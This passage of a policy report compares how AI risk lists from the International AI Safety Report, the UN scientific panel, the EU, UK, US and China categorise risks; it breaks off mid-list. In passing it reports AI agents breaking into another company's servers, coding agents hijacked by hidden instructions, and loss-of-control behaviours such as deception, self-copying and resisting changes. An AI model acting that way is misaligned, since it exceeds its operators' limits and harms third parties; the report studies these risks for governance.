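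In 2025 the United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce and the United Arab Emirates nominated one from its prime minister's office, while India and South Korea nominated university researchers. Officials are more likely than professors to raise their government's objections, but both had the same advisory role.

The only change to the list of countries between the two editions was that the United States was on it in 2025 but not in 2026. According to Bengio, the country gave feedback on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. That decision does not show which of the risks, if any, the United States disputes, and its participation in 2025 did not show that it accepted everything in that edition.

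### Eight risks under three headings

Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the 2025 edition has thirteen entries and the 2026 edition has eight.

| Heading | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
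| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The evidence behind the 2026 entries varies widely. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. On cyberattacks, they cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but could not say whether it will help attackers more than defenders.

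The case for biological risk rests more on what companies could not rule out. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests left open the possibility that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judges that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. It uses evidence published before December 2025, so this judgement predates the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

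The three headings sort risks by two different rules. Malicious use and malfunctions differ by intent, much as security and safety do for Lin and colleagues. Systemic risks arise from wide deployment across society, whether or not anybody means harm. (EU law uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable models, as the 2026 edition notes.) If a patient follows a chatbot's bad medical advice without checking it, the advice falls under reliability, a malfunction, while the patient's habit of trusting the chatbot falls under human autonomy, a systemic risk.

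An AI system that escapes its operators would count as a malfunction. If people gradually stop making their own decisions, the closest entry would be the one on human autonomy. The security practitioners in the American survey used "loss of control" for both.

None of the eight entries is about attacks on AI systems, which are the subject of the technical catalogues. Bengio and colleagues discuss such attacks mainly as a problem for safeguards, since users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first among risks to language-model applications, therefore has no separate entry in this list.

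### How a change of scope removed six risks

Six of the 2025 entries have no counterpart in the 2026 list: bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the divide between countries in AI research. Human autonomy is the only new entry. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the list to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower scope would complement the UN panel's work. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, which distinguished frontier risks from wider concerns such as fairness and privacy.

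The 2025 International AI Safety Report listed bias and privacy violations among well-established harms and noted that the evidence of bias had grown since the interim version. It described loss of control as hypothetical. The 2026 edition dropped bias as a category but kept loss of control, which fits the contributors' aim of studying what scientists understand least.

"Emerging" is not a precise criterion, however. Scams and fake sexual images were also well established in 2025, but they stayed on the list. Bias can affect the most advanced models as well as older ones, so it could reasonably count as a frontier risk too. The British institute that helps run the secretariat had also excluded bias from its focus in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this as a reason, and the two decisions may be unrelated.

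Malicious use went from four of thirteen entries in the first table of contents to four of eight in the second. This change alone does not show that scientists had become more worried about misuse or less worried about discrimination. The AI Risk Repository's counts can be misread in the same way.

Two of the deleted entries also contained security risks. The 2025 entry on privacy covered both accidental leaks and malicious actors who use AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people from large amounts of data. The entry on market concentration covered the risk that a single vulnerability could disrupt many banks and hospitals at once if they depend on the same few AI systems. A minister responsible for critical infrastructure would probably care more about that risk than about most of the eight remaining entries.

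### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They are responsible for the text, unlike the nominees to Bengio's advisory panel.

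The panel first met in March 2026 and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. At the report's United Nations launch, Bengio's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, said they had written the text in about a month and a half. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the report is a body of evidence for policymakers, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel can also publish briefs on single subjects, and issued one on an incident involving AI agents in September 2026.

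The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents findings in seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses of AI in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security, together with wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people rely on
- child safety, personal autonomy and culture
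- how reliable AI is and how people manage and govern it

These are subject areas that cover benefits as well as risks, so they are closer to textbook chapters than to a taxonomy of risks. The text does not explain why security and the environment share the fourth domain, whose key points include both hijacked coding agents and electronic waste.

### The security risks the panel names

Unlike the eight entries of the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel's security domain covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. It starts with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and civilian systems, then turns to attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning and agent hijacking. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

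The panel next lists alignment failures, in which AI behaves contrary to human goals and values. It names bias, deception, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and loss of control, and warns that such failures and security vulnerabilities can worsen each other. It then lists synthetic media that people cannot tell from real recordings, environmental damage, the greater exposure of poorer countries, and the difficulty of verifying that AI systems work as intended.

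The panel covers cyber capabilities in by far the most detail. In tests that began in April 2026, new models found flaws that people had missed for decades, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. With the models' help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel uses these figures to argue that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, and that much therefore depends on who gets access first.

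The order in which the panel lists risks is not a ranking. Its separate discussion of AI agents starts with loss of control and reaches cyberattacks only in the fourth of nine points, while its security domain starts with cyberattacks and names loss of control last among the alignment failures. The panel gives no criterion for either order and describes its selection only as some of the most pressing issues.

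Other domains also include risks that a government might call security risks. The human rights and democracy domain covers mass surveillance, voter manipulation and the concentration of power. The child safety domain covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, one of the British institute's stated concerns. The governance domain includes the danger that criminals will use freely downloadable models to write malware. Anyone who reads only the domain with "security" in its name will miss all of these, and the Repository's domains have the same problem.

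The panel mentions biological weapons only briefly in the security domain and discusses them mainly in its list of evidence gaps. There it concludes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the actual extent of the risk is "poorly understood". This need not conflict with the two surveys, in which experts put weapons near the top of their concerns, because people can reasonably worry a great deal about a risk they can't measure.

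The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military matters, so its text leaves out autonomous weapons and military uses of biological and chemical technology. The panel can cover a terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen, but not an army's. Its mandate also excludes false warnings of a nuclear attack, which the American practitioners feared most in their comments on nuclear weapons. The International AI Safety Report has no entry for military AI either, so neither document has a category for some of the risks that most concern defence ministries.

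### Where the members disagree

The UN panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its preliminary text attributes no disagreement to its own members but reports disputes among other researchers. For example, forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of ten, and some experts dispute whether recent elections show interference by AI. On security, the panel mostly reports gaps in knowledge and does not set out opposing views.

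According to the disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described stronger agreement, calling the findings "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". On her account, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the wording moved towards the centre. This makes the remaining statements more credible but omissions hard to interpret, because the members may have thought a missing risk minor, run out of time or failed to agree on it.

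The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was more informative in this respect. Bengio and his fellow contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". They described three expert views on loss of control: that it is implausible within the next several years, that it is likely, and that it is a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. A government can plan better with three stated positions than with one compromise. The report does not say how many experts held each view. The Delphi survey provides such numbers, but its experts did not have to defend a common text.

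Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. This is some of the best available evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what belongs on a list. But it comes from one of the panel's leaders, and the panel's scope excluded military AI, where the Chinese and Western governments compete most directly.

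### Different mandates, same chair

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Writers | Bengio and a team of more than 30 | The panel's 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate reviewers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
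| Main divisions | Three kinds of risk | Seven subject areas |

Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to complement a UN panel that had not yet met. The panel later covered most of the topics they had dropped, including bias, privacy, environmental damage and market concentration, but its report mentions copyright only in passing. Copyright had its own entry in 2025 and is now almost absent from both reports, although nobody has argued that the problem went away.

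The UN panel's report covers emerging risks, as does the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Both include cyberattacks, biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control, so they agree on a core set of risks. However, the two reports are not independent. Besides Bengio, four of the UN panel's members worked on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as writers, senior advisers or government nominees. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee that year. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition for its account of alignment in the security domain and for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments must act before the evidence is complete. Still, the other 35 panel members had no named role in the 2025 edition, so their acceptance of loss of control as a risk adds support beyond Bengio's own view.

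The scientists agree much less on boundaries. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report classed bias as a malfunction, and the 2026 edition left it out of scope. The UN text lists it twice, as an alignment failure under security and as discrimination under human rights. Bengio defended the panel's refusal to make recommendations by distinguishing truth from preferences, and argued at the launch that mixing them distorts the truth. Whether a biased model discriminates is a question of fact, but whether to class that as a security problem depends on the list's purpose and users, and the scientists had to make that choice themselves.

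## Lists written by governments

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel describe risks but do not tell anyone to act on them. Government lists determine what officials test, what companies must assess and which problems an agency can leave to others. The lists of the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, the United States and China differ in purpose and in legal force.

| Government | Main texts | Purpose | Legal force |
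|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act; General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Regulate the makers of the most capable models | The Act is law and carries fines; the code is a voluntary way to comply |
| United Kingdom | Remit and research agenda of the AI Security Institute | Decide what government scientists test and study | None over companies |
| United States | Remit of a testing centre; executive orders; agency guidance | Direct federal agencies and advise industry | Orders bind agencies; companies take part by choice |
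| China | AI Safety Governance Framework; standard for generative AI services | Guide industry and control what chatbots tell the public | The framework binds nobody; regulators use the standard when they vet chatbots |

### The European Union: risks a company must assess

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places some duties on everyone who makes general-purpose models and stricter ones on makers of models with "systemic risk". The Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

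- It is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

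The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models too.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" more loosely than EU law does. Job losses caused by thousands of cheap, modest models would be a systemic risk in the report but not in EU law.

The Act deals with many other harms elsewhere. For example, its separate rules on "high-risk" uses cover recruitment, so they apply to a program that rejects qualified women for jobs, whether or not it uses an advanced model. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A risk missing from the list may therefore be covered by another part of EU law or reserved to the member states.

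The definition is too general for a company to work out what to test. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. The part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to products built on those models. It lists four risks.

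| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Help that makes attacks with these weapons or materials much easier or much more damaging, and help that leads to accidents |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals |
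| Cyber offence | Help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting |

Providers must always assess these four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and must also look for other systemic risks in their own models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), before a major decision, such as a release or a large training run, the company lists possible risks from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

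Although the European list is open-ended, the four named risks will probably get most of the attention. A regulator can easily see that a company has skipped its cyber-offence tests, but would find it much harder to show that the company should have thought of a risk nobody had named. Large-scale discrimination, for example, could qualify as a risk to fundamental rights, but the company would first have to decide that its model poses such a risk on a systemic scale.

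Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and xAI signed only this chapter, but the Act binds them both. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

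A list enforced by fines favours risks that officials can trace to one company's model. All four named risks concern something a model can do or tends to do, so its developer can look for them before release. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report listed a different kind of risk, that many banks and hospitals depend on the same few AI systems. No single developer could test for this, because it arises from the choices of thousands of customers. A competition authority or a bank regulator would be better placed to deal with it.

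The four risks also overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to, its developer has reason to examine both loss of control and cyber offence. Overlap matters less here than in the Delphi survey, where it could distort the ranking, because the code doesn't rank its risks. At worst, a company wastes some effort assessing the same danger twice.

Attacks on AI systems are not among the four either, but the chapter requires companies to guard against them. Companies must take safety measures against harm from the model and security measures against its theft. "Security" in the chapter's title therefore has the narrow, technical sense, while "public security" in the Act's definition refers to protecting people.

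### The United Kingdom: risks for government scientists

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* calls it the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances. The institute was to evaluate capabilities useful for both good and harm, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. When the institute changed its name, Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) noted that its early remit had included misinformation and bias.

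The UK's renamed AI Security Institute concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias. The government also announced closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Each of these partners is already responsible for something on the new list. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

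Every example in the announcement involves a person who means harm. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, repeated the same examples in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. On the same day, however, the government told Parliament in a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, citing the International AI Safety Report. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's work, although the headline examples no longer included it.

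The institute (UK AISI) published a research agenda in May 2025. techUK (2025), a trade association, summarises its three parts as priority risks, better evaluations, and the alignment and control of AI. The priority risks include cyber misuse, dangerous uses of chemistry and biology, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. The press release leaves out about half of these subjects. UK AISI describes the agenda as a snapshot and has revised it as capabilities and government priorities have changed.

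The press release explained the institute's purpose to the public and Britain's allies, while the research agenda had to be useful to scientists looking for jobs, grants or collaborators. Neither covers all the dangers the government recognises. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a "context-based" approach in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. For example, the bodies that enforce equality and data protection law are still responsible for dealing with a biased recruitment program.

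#### What testing can and cannot reach

Laboratory tests suit some of these risks better than others. For example, testers can set a model a hacking task and record whether it succeeds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute examined the abilities of more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology. In April 2026, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, said the institute had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* also gives the institute's estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months in the recent past.

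A test of this kind gives little information about what happens after thousands of organisations come to depend on AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the institute on this problem, with detailed evidence from energy and water companies. The project examines reliance on a few suppliers, staff who lose their skills, and failures that spread from one system to another. None of these risks appears in the announcement of the new name. The researchers use interviews, surveys and workshops because there is no single model to test. The institute's societal resilience team also studies how people use AI in real-world settings.

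UK AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now emerging during development, before a model's release. Few entries in the AI Risk Repository concern this stage, so counting entries in older lists would understate the danger.

The institute cannot make developers address these risks, and writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It also cannot require them to give it access to their models. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and the institute resumed its tests only in October 2026.

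The British government may give some of the categories legal force. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised changes to a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and attacks that use AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. She added, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident. In that case, a hospital would have to report a break-in by a rogue AI agent, but the agent's developer would not.

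#### The Alan Turing Institute's five threats

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published its own list on 23 September 2026. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* gives the institute's five priority threats as cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The institute receives public money but is a charity, and its list is advice to the government.

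The source quoted in NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* separates misalignment from loss of control, which the EU code combines. Under its test for meaningful control, decision-makers need a reliable basis for assessing the evidence, challenging the options and enforcing an alternative. People can fail that test even if the AI does exactly what its makers intended. For example, if an army's planning system gives excellent advice so quickly that officers approve it unread, they have lost meaningful control of a well-aligned system. Conversely, if engineers catch a model lying during a test and shut it down, they have kept control of a misaligned model.

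The army's system would probably not count as loss of control under the EU code, because the officers could still switch it off. It is closer to the "gradually ceding agency" that worried many of the American security practitioners. The remedies also differ. The Turing Institute's paper suggests that keeping control may require people to accept slower decisions or worse performance, which is unrelated to how a developer trains a model.

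The Turing Institute also recommends research on containment and AI-assisted cyber defence, binding rules, and international testing. It describes an AI "kill switch" as a metaphor that engineers have not yet turned into a proven solution. Unlike the AI Security Institute, it isn't limited to the work of one government body, so it can recommend laws as well as experiments.

### The United States: from twelve risks to a few

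In July 2024, NIST published a profile of the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. President Biden had ordered the work in 2023. The profile has twelve categories. Four concern what a model produces: information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confident falsehoods; violent or hateful material; and obscene or abusive material. Six concern effects on people and society: loss of privacy, bias, environmental damage, the spread of unreliable information, infringement of intellectual property, and people's tendency to trust AI too much. The other two are information security and faults in components from other suppliers.

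NIST wrote the profile for any organisation that builds or uses generative AI, and its roughly 200 suggested actions are all voluntary. The list is broad largely because an organisation such as a bank that uses a chatbot has to worry about copyright and false answers as well as hackers. The information security category covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that people carry out with them. NIST's later taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a separate work for specialists.

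President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general framework that the profile builds on. These subjects correspond to at least three of the profile's twelve risks.

In June 2025, the administration turned NIST's US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In it, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

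"Demonstrable" could mean that harm has already happened, or only that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability. Biological weapons fit the second meaning much better, because the strongest evidence of that risk comes from tests. Testers can also demonstrate bias by submitting the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the results. The word alone therefore doesn't explain what the list leaves out, and the administration's political priorities probably matter more.

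The department also told CAISI to compare American AI with that of "adversaries", and to look for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. This sorts risks by a model's country of origin, which the EU code does not do. A hidden backdoor would be the same technical fault in an American or a Chinese model, but a centre that competes with China on behalf of American industry has a particular reason to look for one in the Chinese model.

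#### Cyber risk comes first

The American list focused even more on cyberattacks in 2026. In May, CAISI agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) links the change in attitude to Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public and gave to a group of American companies because it was so good at finding critical software flaws.

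*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

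Only cyber capability can make a model "covered" under this order. A model with dangerous biological capabilities but poor hacking skills would not qualify. Biological weapons remain in CAISI's remit, so their absence from this definition does not show that the government considers them less serious. The order gives much of the work to agencies that protect computer networks, and a separate section directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. That section does affect the public directly, but it relies on existing criminal laws.

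In September, another order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the law allows. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also called for a federal definition of SI within 60 days. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new term is easy to confuse with "superintelligence" as most other writers use it, for systems far more capable than people. The Turing Institute, for instance, means systems that exceed human abilities at almost all important cognitive tasks, whereas an American agency's guidance on "SI incidents" may concern an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

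The same month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

#### New categories for incidents

Agencies have since had to deal with AI systems that do harm without an attacker. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harm due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a two-part revision of its guide to handling cyber incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover other AI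 incidents.

This division reflects the guide NIST already had. NIST's staff know how to respond to an intrusion, so attacks on AI fit into existing procedures, while misuse and malfunction are grouped together because neither fits. Yet the two have little in common, since investigators need to find a criminal after a fraud with a cloned voice, but a fault after a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose.

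In October, NIST, NSA and CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) defined a narrower category, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak customer records, they would not treat the leak primarily as a control incident, because an attacker directed it.

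An AI system is the source of a control incident but the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without any hacking. "Control incident" is also a much milder category than "loss of control", since the operator might stop the agent within a minute. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents.

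By late 2026, the American texts again covered more than cyber, biological and chemical risks. In November, NIST also asked for public comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much better people do at a task, such as making a weapon, with a model's help than without it.

Bias hasn't disappeared completely either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six working groups, including one on bias and other limitations of generative AI, which also covers misinformation and leaks of sensitive data. The group aims to make language models more useful to intelligence analysts. The 2024 profile treated biased output as a possible harm to the public, while this group treats it as a flaw in a tool the government wants to use.

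The testing centre's small budget limits what it can do with any list. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the AP article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The two governments also differ in tone. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the British institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

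### China: one word for safety and security

China's best-known list is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, released the first edition in September 2024 and the second, Framework 2.0, on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps its influence over AI policy through TC260's updates.

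TC260 translated the word *anquan* in its framework's Chinese title as "safety". Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* translates it as "security". The word also appears in the committee's own name, where it is translated as part of "cybersecurity". A reader who sorted English titles into safety policies and security policies could count the same Chinese document twice.

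The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so it also removes a distinction the British government relied on. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, they used the change to explain why it would no longer focus on bias. A translator who used *anquan* for both words would give the institute the same name before and after. Chinese officials can still leave bias out of a document, but not by switching from one word to the other.

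TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has two main categories: inherent risks of the technology and risks in its application. Framework 2.0 has three.

| Category in Framework 2.0 | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risks inherent in the technology | Models and algorithms, data, and AI systems | Poisoned training data, unreliable output, stolen models |
| Risks from applying the technology | Networks, information content, the physical world, and people's thinking | Cyberattacks, fake content, crime, help with weapons |
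| Secondary risks from its use | Society, the environment and ethics | Lost jobs, discrimination, dependence on human-like chatbots, AI that escapes human control |

The scheme sorts risks by how far they are from the technology. It therefore groups attacks on AI systems with faults that arise without an attacker, as the breadth of *anquan* would suggest. Misuse falls mostly in the second category. The third covers changes that build up as people use AI, and is the closest to what the International AI Safety Report calls systemic risk.

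The first edition listed loss of control last among the ethical risks, warning that AI might copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people. Framework 2.0 also puts it with ethics, among the secondary risks, but makes preventing it a guiding principle. Its position in the list is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The text also uses "loss of control" for a quite different danger in the second category, that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

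Several Chinese entries have no equivalent among the risks named by the other three governments. The first edition lists the risk that certain countries may use export restrictions and other barriers to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. One such restriction is the US limit on sales of advanced chips to China, which Washington considers a security measure. The first edition also covers "information cocoons", in which algorithms show people only what they already like, and "cognitive warfare", in which propaganda made with AI interferes in another country's affairs. The EU's harmful manipulation category overlaps with cognitive warfare, but the EU defines it by what a model can do, whereas the Chinese entry stresses sovereignty.

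TC260 also warns that AI may change how people think about employment, having children and education, and so disturb traditional society. It treats these changed attitudes as a risk in themselves, even if the people who hold them are content, whereas Western lists usually count lost jobs or unfair treatment as the harm.

#### Guidance with countermeasures, and rules for chatbots

The framework is guidance, which Haynes Boone describes as "non-binding yet helpful". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the framework's central feature is its pairing of particular risks with technical countermeasures. This suits a document for industry, since an engineer who reads about poisoned data also needs to know how to counter it. Carnegie also highlights a recommendation to establish a system for assessing AI safety, but notes that the science of measuring safety is immature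 everywhere.

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the framework's new edition gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The framework also grades risks by severity. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presents this grading as a way to balance innovation with governance, and the framework as an effort to build global consensus. That aim may partly explain why the framework's main headings would look familiar to foreign readers.

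The document closer to Chinese regulators' daily work is less familiar. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the country's market regulator and standards administration, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in training data and in what chatbots produce, in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, support for separatism or damage to the country's image
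- discriminatory content
- commercial violations, such as the theft of trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- content too unreliable for sensitive services, such as medical advice

The standard is officially a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment, which draws on the standard, and register with the authorities before offering such a chatbot to the public. Providers also need one set of test questions that the chatbot should refuse and another that it should answer, so they can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

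The standard's categories describe what a chatbot might write, rather than AI capabilities or accidents, largely because the regulator uses the standard to vet public chatbots. Political speech comes first, although the British institute excludes freedom of speech from its focus and the American commerce secretary has condemned censorship in the name of security. The standard has no headings for weapons or loss of control. Framework 2.0 covers poisoned data, terrorist weapons and runaway AI, but someone who read only the standard would think Beijing cares mainly about propaganda.

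In May 2026, China's TC260 issued further ethics and safety guidelines, covering personal information, automated decisions, the labelling of AI content, algorithms and intellectual property. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), they create no new rules and aim mainly to help companies, especially smaller ones, apply existing laws. The guidelines include intellectual property under *anquan* (safety or security), although the International AI Safety Report dropped it as a category in 2026.

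## The lists side by side

Several teams have tried to measure how much official texts agree by sorting the risks they list under a single scheme and counting the matches. These counts cover only some of the lists described so far, so comparing the rest requires a crosswalk.

### Counting what official texts share

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government texts with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The government texts are the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese rules. The company policies mostly list what customers may not do with a model. The researchers read every line, noted each risk, merged those that differed only in wording, and grouped the risks into progressively broader categories. They did this by hand because a language model might have introduced errors. The resulting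 scheme has four main headings, divided into 16 groups, 45 categories and 314 risk types.

The total is 314 partly because the team divided two subjects, discrimination and privacy, so finely. It combined kinds of discrimination with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to get 60 types, and kinds of privacy violation with kinds of data to get another 72. Together these make up 42% of the total.

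At the level of 45 categories, the EU texts cover 23 and the Chinese texts 23. The American order covers 20 according to a figure caption and 16 according to the text. The paper also says that all three governments share seven categories but then names ten:

- automated decision-making
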